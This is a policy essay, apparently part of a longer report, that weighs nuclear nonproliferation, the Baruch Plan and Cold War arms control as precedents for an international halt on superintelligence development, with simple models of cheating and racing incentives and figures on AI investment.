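Robichaud thinks about two dozen countries keep some ability to build the bomb as a hedge but have not built it. This counts against the view that only technical difficulty limits the number of nuclear-armed countries. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, suggested that view in 1960 when he wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Analysts also sometimes overrated the technical difficulty. In 1966 the Americans judged that South Africa would need substantial outside help, but it went on to make six weapons.

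By 1985 the American intelligence community had concluded that weak demand was the main explanation. Lavoy quotes its finding that governments in the developing world had weaker incentives to get the bomb than analysts had once believed, and that most changes over the previous decade had increased the disadvantages of getting it or reduced the expected benefits. Nuclear power had also lost much of its appeal, so fewer countries had a civilian reason to acquire the technology.

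Demand for the bomb was weak partly because other countries worked to weaken it. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than alliance guarantees, export controls or the threat of force. Regional treaties strengthened the norm. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the first of them, the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, and each could then be more confident that its neighbours were not building nuclear weapons. Robichaud sees this as solving a collective action problem, since each state could safely abstain if the others did.

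Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, try to explain why some countries went nuclear and others gave up. For each country that might have built the bomb, they coded how serious a threat it faced, how strong it was compared with its adversaries, and how much protection it had from allies. Without the alliance, it is hard to explain why a country such as West Germany, which had a powerful enemy and a powerful protector, didn't build the bomb.

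The treaty's effect is hard to separate from all this. Countries that did not want the bomb gave up little by signing, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted it or already had it, stayed out. The membership list would therefore look impressive even if the treaty had changed nobody's mind. Egypt had dropped its attempt before the treaty existed, and the superpowers were pressing their allies while they negotiated it. But the treaty probably made that pressure more effective, because inspectors could document a violation and other governments could cite the violator's promise. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) says the treaty's effect on the numbers "can be debated", which seems right.

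Only some of these causes would carry over to a halt. The United States and China could put pressure on smaller countries, as Washington and Moscow did. Security guarantees would be harder to copy, since an American promise to defend an ally replaces much of what the ally would want a bomb for, and there is no obvious equivalent for superintelligence. Such promises have also become less credible. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine written security assurances when it agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on its soil, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Weak demand for superintelligence would help the halt only if governments came to share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears.

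In 1965 the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the American and Soviet arms race continued. The race continued, and the two sides still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them at the end of the Cold War, but nearly all other countries went on abstaining. Critics call the NPT a cartel of the great powers, yet most other states have put up with it for more than half a century.

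### The treaty in 2026

The number of nuclear states has not changed since North Korea's test, but no treaty has limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces since New START expired. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, and Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023.

The NPT review conference that spring broke down over Iran. The talks lasted four weeks, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the breakdown mainly to the Iran conflict,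 but also describes it as the latest sign of a system under strain.

Each of the last three conferences failed over a different regional dispute. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The failures did not change the parties' obligations under the treaty, but they suggest that a body needing everyone's consent can be blocked by disputes that have little to do with its purpose. The council in the November 2025 agreement would also decide by consensus.

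Iran is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but inspectors can see very little of its nuclear programme. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, and the agency has since inspected only the Bushehr power plant. Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites, and they cannot say what has happened to its stock of near-weapons-grade uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In November 2026 Iran told the agency it would not discuss resuming inspections while under threat of attack, though it reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to full safeguards once conditions allow.

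In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The complaint was that Iran had failed to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and quotes an Iranian spokesman who blamed any "non-compliance" on the attacks.

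Iranian politicians had already threatened to leave the treaty in earlier disputes. In November members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of the parliament's national security committee, said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Iran could therefore still count as a success for the nonproliferation regime, since it has no known bomb, or become the second country to leave the treaty and build one. If it built one, other countries would have to live with that under the NPT, as they have with North Korea's bomb.

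### Zero compared with a few

The NPT regime failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the world survived. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a single superintelligence would kill everyone, so in their view a halt with the NPT's record would have failed. DAL considers this the most important but least interesting objection to using the NPT as a model for AI.

DAL adds that a limit of zero makes cheating more tempting. If two rivals agree to keep 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 1,800, the other can still retaliate, so the cheater gains little. If they agree on zero and one secretly builds 800, it may be able to dominate the other completely. DAL thinks this explains why American and Russian treaties always left both sides with large arsenals, and why the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to work toward disarmament. For the same reason, a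 government that secretly built a superintelligence while everyone else abstained could hope for far more than North Korea gained by becoming the ninth nuclear state.

A leader who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence would see no such prize. DAL's point applies to leaders who think they could control superintelligence, and a strict halt would increase the prize for them.

Zero violations is a demanding standard, even if each actor is unlikely to break the halt. Suppose that twenty governments or companies could build a superintelligence if they broke the halt, and that each has an illustrative 2 percent chance of doing so while it lasts. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each actor's chance would have to fall to about 0.26 percent.

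| Actors able to build a superintelligence | Chance that none does, at 2% each | Highest risk per actor that gives 95% safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.05% |

The failure rate of nuclear nonproliferation is far above 0.26 percent. DAL counts ten countries that built the bomb and about a dozen more that seriously pursued it before giving up, so about 45 percent of the serious pursuers succeeded. Excluding the five countries that the NPT recognises, five out of about seventeen succeeded, or 29 percent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the regime, because it includes only countries that tried, while many of the twenty actors in the example would never try. If the five successes are instead combined with Robichaud's two dozen countries that could build the bomb and have not, the rate is about one in six, which is still more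 than sixty times 0.26 percent.

The independence assumption matters less than one might expect. With twenty actors at 2 percent each, the chance that none succeeds is between 60 and 98 percent, however their decisions are linked. It is 60 percent if no two could both succeed, and 98 percent if either all succeed or none do. Real governments do influence one another. McNamara, for example, tied India's and Japan's motivation to China's. If a shared cause, such as a general loss of faith in the treaty, drives the decisions, breaches cluster, and the chance of having none is higher than the 67 percent for independent decisions with the same average risk. However, a loss of faith would also raise each actor's risk above 2 percent.

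The example also assumes that every actor who breaks the rules builds a superintelligence. Companies have already trained models well above the draft's limit of 10^24 operations without creating one, so a cheater would probably have to go far past the limit, and others might catch it first. If they stopped half of the attempts in time, the risk per actor would fall to 1 percent and the chance of no superintelligence would rise to 82 percent. The gap between the limit and the computing needed for a superintelligence would shrink if researchers found ways to do more with less.

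### What the proponents can answer

In the same note to their draft, Yudkowsky and Soares list India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as countries that got the bomb despite the NPT, and write that even one superintelligence built by a country outside their treaty would be comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". They therefore want stricter rules than the NPT's. For example, countries that refused to join their treaty could not own large numbers of AI chips or the machines to make them. This shows that the drafters understand the problem, but it is not evidence that governments would enforce the rules.

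DAL's critics have also replied that the world never tried very hard at nonproliferation. The documents Lavoy reviews provide good evidence for this. In 1966 American analysts doubted that Washington and Moscow would give nonproliferation priority over their other goals. A few years earlier, American officials had considered destroying China's nuclear plants, perhaps jointly with the Soviet Union, but Moscow refused. An American assessment in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb was not significant enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". Governments let some countries get the bomb because they could tolerate the result. If they truly believed that a superintelligence would kill them, they would presumably make much greater sacrifices to prevent one. The reply is sound, but it means that a halt again depends on governments believing in the danger, and that the nuclear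 record is poor evidence of what an all-out effort would achieve.

Another reply is that the halt need only last until somebody solves alignment. If the chance that some actor would break it were 2 percent a year, the halt would have an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years, 67 percent of lasting twenty and 45 percent of lasting forty. The NPT's start was discouraging, since India tested its device only four years after the treaty took effect. But an unreliable halt can still be much better than none. Someone who thinks unrestricted development has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a halt has a one-in-three chance of failing and leaving the same danger, would put the risk under a halt at about 32 percent.

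Someone who puts the original risk at 5 percent would see it fall to less than 2 percent, but might worry more about who would break the halt. The cheater would probably be a secretive government with few scruples, while more careful developers obeyed the rules. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Yudkowsky and Soares think the cheater's character makes no difference, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it. But someone who thinks the builder might keep control of it could consider a halt that only the honest observe worse than no halt.

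The number of actors may also be much smaller than twenty. If only the United States and China could build a superintelligence, a 2 percent risk for each would leave a 96 percent chance of success. DAL expects the number to be large, because a few hundred good engineers with a data centre might be enough, and because companies and criminals could try as well as states. Scher and colleagues' estimate that other developers would need only a couple of years to catch up, if nobody stopped them, also supports this. Under a working halt, the number would depend on how well the parties kept chips away from everyone else. Even if only the United States and China were left, nobody could force them to comply, so 2 percent might be too low for them.

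## What the great powers were asked to give up

The NPT required little of the countries that did most to enforce it. It let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and their main new duty was not to help anyone else get the bomb, which they seldom wanted to do anyway. France and China did not even join until 1992. A halt to superintelligence would put the heaviest burden on the strongest countries, because the United States and China would have to stop first and would have the most AI development to stop. Even if nonproliferation worked fairly well, it may be a poor guide to whether those two would accept a halt.

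### The superpowers as a cartel

Some scholars see the NPT as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced everyone else to stay non-nuclear, while others see it as a grand bargain, in which most countries accepted the rules because they got something in return. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that it had to be both. Some states will comply only under pressure, which works only if the superpowers apply it together. But the superpowers can keep up that pressure only if most other states comply voluntarily.

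Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which disrupted their alliances. France, for example, left NATO's military command six years after its first nuclear test, and China, whose bomb programme the Soviet Union had helped, became a Soviet enemy. Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the NPT. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and the data support their theory. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which previous studies had not found.

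If this theory is right, the treaty did more than its critics admit, but it did so because two rivals wanted the same thing and gave up little to get it. The United States and China might cooperate in the same way once both had stopped pursuing superintelligence, but the theory doesn't explain how to get them to stop.

The NPT asked the nuclear powers for one large sacrifice, the promise in Article VI to negotiate toward disarmament. The United States and Russia have cut their combined stockpile to fewer than 11,000 weapons since the end of the Cold War, but none of the five nuclear powers in the treaty has disarmed, and China is adding weapons. The countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons have had no way to enforce the promise. This is a bad sign for a halt to superintelligence, but not a conclusive one, because the draft agreements on AI include deadlines, inspectors and penalties,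 which Article VI lacks.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, put the objection more generally. They compare several ways for countries to govern a powerful technology with military uses, and find a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, which they call NPT+. Under it, a few states keep the technology and observe norms about using it, and all other states go without it. They think NPT+ may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, but that it might work less well than it has for nuclear weapons. Verified limits on every state, such as the halt, would address more of the risks, but they find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

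When the United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, it still had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Under the halt, countries would keep the AI they already have, since Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current, safe applications. But a government that believes it could control a superintelligence would see today's AI as a poor substitute.

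Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss another option, an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced form of the technology. It would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on everyone, but it might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell which approach is the most feasible for AI. Many scholars and officials favoured a monopoly in the early nuclear era, and the United States formally proposed one in 1946.

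### The American offer of 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and its government was seriously considering giving it up. No other episode comes as close to what the halt would require of the leading AI powers. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this episode in detail for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

The idea was older than the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr took it to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 but failed to persuade them, and Roosevelt came away suspecting him of being a security risk. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who were running American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on controlling atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State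 James Byrnes set up a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March 1946, assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, do all the dangerous work. The authority would own every uranium mine, refinery and fuel plant in the world, run its own reactors, and research both peaceful and military uses of atomic energy. National governments would shut down anything with a military application. They could still run power stations, using fuel from the authority and accepting its licences and inspections.

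The consultants also proposed that the authority spread its plants among many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its material and facilities in phases, and would keep making bombs until the authority existed. The report did not explain what would happen to the bombs already built. Zaidi and Dafoe think the omission was probably deliberate, because some people wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the United Nations to keep them for policing.

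The plan had a serious technical flaw. The consultants hoped the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for weapons, but other scientists soon pointed out that this was impractical. According to a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2026, enforcement would also have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, and therefore on the United States and the Soviet Union working together.

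President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and made important changes to it. He left mining and refining to private companies. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which might include atomic attack, and proposed ending the permanent Security Council members' veto on atomic matters. He also put a survey of Soviet uranium resources first in the sequence and required nothing comparable from the United States at that point.

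Baruch presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946, saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" ("quick" is an old word for the living). Williams (2005), in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the plan revolutionary.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan. Every country would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have disarmed almost immediately, with only Soviet law to prevent a secret Soviet bomb. Historians believe Moscow never expected Washington to accept.

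Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, publicly attacked the American plan in September. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to negotiate with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. Yet Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both things before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have left the process partway through with little loss.

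By then the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and neither slowed its bomb programme during the talks. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had so many causes that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, because the United States had cut its army after the war and the Soviet Union had a very large one. Many also believed they could stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb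 in 1949, only a year later than Bush and Conant's estimate.

Once the Americans had used their bomb, Stalin committed himself to building one, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine the plan succeeding only if history had gone very differently, for example if Stalin had died in 1945, if the two sides had been equally strong, or if leaders had cared much more about the long-term danger of an arms race.

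Hatz reports a simpler explanation from a 2025 RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it preserves one country's technological advantage.

The halt avoids some of these problems, since China and the United States would stop at the same time and neither would have to reveal what it had first. But a freeze preserves any lead that exists when it starts. If the United States is about six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, China would be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the halt lasts. American officials could complain that they were giving up an advantage, as Groves and his allies did. Both complaints could be sincere, and each could make the other side more suspicious.

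Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more important distinction between a bomb, which protects its owner, and a superintelligence, which would kill him. If Stalin had believed that the first Soviet test would probably kill everyone in Moscow, he would have had a reason to hold back that no treaty could have given him.

### Limits between rivals, 1963 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited their weapons, signing the first SALT agreements in 1972. Just afterward, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan*, whose preface presented the failure of 1946 as instructive for the next round of talks. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to surrender sovereignty and presents SALT as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate when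 their existence is at stake.

These agreements are a better precedent for a halt than the NPT because the strongest states limited themselves. In most of them, though, each side kept another way of doing much the same thing.

| Agreement | What both sides gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests, which continued for decades |
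| SALT I (1972) | Building more launchers for long-range missiles | Freedom to put more warheads on each missile |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defending the whole country against missiles | The ability to retaliate |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of medium range, 2,692 of which they destroyed | Similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft |
| START (1991) | Warheads above a limit of 6,000 each | 6,000 warheads each |

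The ABM Treaty is the closest thing to a counterexample to Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit the missile defences they deployed and not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each deliberately left its population exposed to the other's missiles. But missile defence was expensive and nobody was sure it would work, so they were giving up a doubtful prospect. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it thought defences against smaller countries had become both feasible and necessary.

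Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other's weapons. The dates fit this argument, since there was no serious agreement in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The two arsenals didn't have to be equal, as long as each side could do terrible damage to the other. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. By this argument, agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like and what they would gain from restraint.

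A cap on warheads required the superpowers to give up much less than a cap on AI would require of the United States and China. Once a country could reliably destroy its enemy after being attacked, extra warheads added little. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off at that point, and that AI has no obvious point at which its value levels off. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that what matters with nuclear weapons is whether a country has one, since even a crude, old bomb transforms its position, whereas the value of AI increases continuously, so there is always a reason to want a better system than the rival's.

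Nuclear weapons may go on limiting what anyone can do with AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will not make it safe to attack a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. A disarming first strike would be extremely complex and impossible to rehearse realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, winning the AI race would be worth less than many people imagine, and countries would lose less by giving it up. But he is writing about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across most tasks, and his argument is less reassuring about AI that greatly outperforms everyone trying to stop it. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders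 will act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong.

In a chapter of that volume, Vaynman, who helped develop the cartel theory of the NPT, and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that checking on one would expose secrets about the other. They would have a cartel of leading states and companies enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware, instead of limiting AI. This agreement would be much easier to reach than a halt because nobody would have to stop developing AI, but for the same reason it would do nothing about the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

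### What a leader would have to believe

Yudkowsky and Soares expect leaders who understand the danger to stop. With a simple model, we can ask how strongly a leader would have to believe in the danger, and how much he would have to trust his rival, before he would stop.

Suppose that a leader is deciding whether to race for superintelligence against one rival. Let p be his estimate of the chance that a superintelligence, once built, kills everyone. Let G be what he gains if he wins, and L what he loses if everyone dies, both compared with how things are now. If the rival abstains, racing is worth (1 − p)G − pL, and abstaining is worth nothing either way. He gains by racing only if

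p < G / (G + L).

The leader in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent, will race unless he considers extinction more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. Most people would easily judge it that bad, but plenty of rulers have started wars at worse odds for themselves. At 10 percent, which Scher and colleagues think should be enough to motivate a halt, he will race unless he considers extinction more than nine times as bad. At 95 percent, which is nearer to Yudkowsky and Soares's own view, he would race only if he considered winning more than 19 times as good as extinction is bad, which is hard to imagine anybody thinking.

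Now suppose that the rival will race whatever the leader does, and that the risk of extinction is p in either case. If the leader stays out, the rival wins with probability 1 − p. Assume that losing is as bad for the leader as winning is good, so a loss is worth −G to him. Staying out is then worth −(1 − p)G − pL. If he races with an even chance of winning, his possible gain and loss cancel, and racing is worth −pL. The extinction term is the same in both cases, so racing is better by (1 − p)G unless extinction is certain. A leader who feared superintelligence and put the risk at 50 percent could therefore still choose to race.

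In reality he would be unsure about the rival. If he thinks the rival will abstain with probability s, combining the two cases gives a single condition. He does better by abstaining when

s × p × L > (1 − p) × G.

The table gives the confidence in the rival that he needs, for two illustrative views of how bad extinction is.

| Leader's estimate of the extinction risk | Confidence needed if extinction is 20 times as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if it is 100 times as bad |
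|---|---|---|
| 1% | No confidence is enough | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 25% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |

A leader therefore needs some belief in the danger and some assurance that the rival has stopped, but more of one makes up for less of the other. At a 5 percent risk, and with extinction 20 times as bad as winning is good, he would want inspections good enough to make him almost sure that the rival had stopped. At a 10 percent risk, slightly less than even odds that the rival had stopped would be enough. Persuading leaders that superintelligence is dangerous would make the inspectors' job easier, which counts in Yudkowsky and Soares's favour.

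The model leaves out some important things, including that joining a race may make it more dangerous. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. Suppose a leader puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if only the rival races, and considers extinction 20 times as bad as winning is good. He should stay out if joining would add more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk. But he may think his own engineers are more careful than the rival's, or dread the rival's victory more than he wants his own. Either would push him toward racing, and both seem likely in Washington and Beijing.

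The bomb fits the model too. For Stalin in 1946, p was close to zero because his own programme was not going to kill him. That put the left side of the condition close to zero, so no amount of trust in Truman would have made abstaining worthwhile. By the 1970s, both sides' ability to retaliate had made G small, and limits became possible. With superintelligence, G looks enormous to anyone who expects to control it, so the case for a halt has to rest on p being high.

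### Superintelligence as a common enemy

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that the halt asks too much of the great powers. They write that nobody is remotely close to being able to harness superintelligence for benefits. If so, the great powers would not be giving up any benefits they could have obtained. In the model's terms, p is so high that G hardly matters.

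This is a good answer for superintelligence itself, but the halt would also stop work well short of it. The United States and China would give up several more generations of AI that might be safe and very useful, both militarily and economically, to avoid one that would not be safe. They would have to recognize this as a real loss and judge it worthwhile.

David Abecassis, who helped write the November 2025 agreement, accepts that a halt requires sacrifices. In MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), he argues that the best comparison for the halt is a military coalition of rivals against a common threat, rather than nonproliferation or arms control. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War, 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist,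 allied with Stalin against Hitler. Countries will also spend heavily in such an emergency. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual economic output.

Abecassis describes a plausible world in which one of the United States and China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other governments and companies hold a range of views, and some are hostile to any halt and tempted by unlimited power. He argues that threats of retaliation would not deter the hostile ones, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build a superintelligence. This split between the two great powers fits the model quite well. The convinced government would need hardly any assurance about its partner, while the doubtful one, if it put the risk at 10 percent, would need a moderate amount.

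He also says the comparison is weak in places, because the threat may not be clear, external or possible to defeat. He expects the threat to become clearer with time, and suggests that people may come to see a data centre full of superhuman AIs as something like a hostile foreign country.

Another limitation of the historical coalitions is that their members did not have to disarm in front of the rivals they fought beside. Most were arming as fast as they could. During the alliance against Hitler, for example, the United States and Britain built the atomic bomb and kept it secret from their Soviet ally, whose spies found out anyway. Within a year of victory, the same allies were failing to agree on the Baruch Plan. In China, Nationalist and Communist troops were fighting each other again by 1941, with the Japanese still in the country. So the coalitions are good evidence that fear can make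 enemies cooperate, but poor evidence that it can make them give up a weapon they might later want to use against each other.

Abecassis would say that superintelligence is the threat and not a weapon, so governments have nothing to hold back. A government that fully agreed would have no reason to cheat, but one that was only worried might join the coalition and keep a secret programme in case its partner did the same, much as Stalin did.

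### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Neither the United States nor China had adopted a halt as its policy by December 2026. The Trump administration's main statement on AI, from July 2025, is called *Winning the Race*. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank in Virginia, criticised it in July 2026 for discussing innovation with little geopolitical perspective, and described American and Chinese goals for the world order as fundamentally at odds. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, but its purpose would be to share the technology and coordinate rules, not to stop development.

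The United States and China have reached one small agreement on military AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was planning to hand that decision to a machine, so neither had to give anything up.

China also has less practice at this kind of agreement than the Soviet Union had by the end of the Cold War. It has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear arsenal, and it usually argues that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. If Beijing applied the same principle to AI, it would expect the United States to stop first. A brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, describes how nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has broken down in recent years, leaving all three with reasons to compete.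 It argues that cooperation is still in the interest of all three and that they could revive it.

Some supporters of a halt have looked for a way to start without the superpowers. A LessWrong post by eva b introduces a proposal for middle powers to form a coalition that would deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building a superintelligence. The middle powers have good reason to want this, because otherwise they would have to side with a superpower and hope that it avoids extinction and respects their sovereignty once it dominates the world. They could not force either superpower to stop. Their leverage would come mainly from supplies that both need, such as the most advanced machines for making AI chips. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

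## The commercial value of AI

Commercial interests would be a much bigger obstacle to a halt on superintelligence than they were to the nuclear treaties. A nuclear warhead earns its owner no income. Countries can also generate nuclear electricity without warheads, so the NPT could offer peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. AI companies, however, sell what a halt would restrict. The research that makes their next model more profitable also brings superintelligence closer, so governments would have no harmless version to offer in exchange. The companies also employ the researchers, own the data centres and can lobby against a ban.

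### Separating the profit from the danger

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use". They write that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing used fuel have no peaceful purpose, and a power station can run without either. AI has no similar lines, since a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

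They overstate the nuclear half of this, since some countries reprocess used fuel to make new fuel for their power stations, and enrichment plants can supply either power stations or weapons. But a country that only wants electricity can avoid the problem by buying its fuel abroad instead of enriching its own.

AI has a partial equivalent, because training a model and running a finished one are separate activities. A bank or hospital can pay to use a model without being able to train one. A halt could forbid most training while letting people keep using existing models. But customers will usually pay more for a more capable model. The NPT would have been much harder to negotiate if nuclear power stations had made more money the closer their fuel came to weapons grade.

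Companies also do most of the work on AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable machine learning models in 2023, when companies built 51 and governments built two.

### The sums involved

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes this figure from a Bloomberg count. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier. The total is rough because some leases run for 30 years and some of the money is for other things, such as content deals.

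In 2026, Amazon expects to invest $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at up to $828 billion and compares it with the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment in American AI data centres from 2025 to 2032. That would average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country devoted to its canals, railways, electrification or highways.

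*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures has already passed $100 billion in 2026. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, which makes sense only if they expect far more income later.

Ordinary businesses have been slower to take up AI than the investment might suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They also find that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far.

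In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), an economist who advised President Obama, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the extra spending on data centres. He estimates that the spending had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

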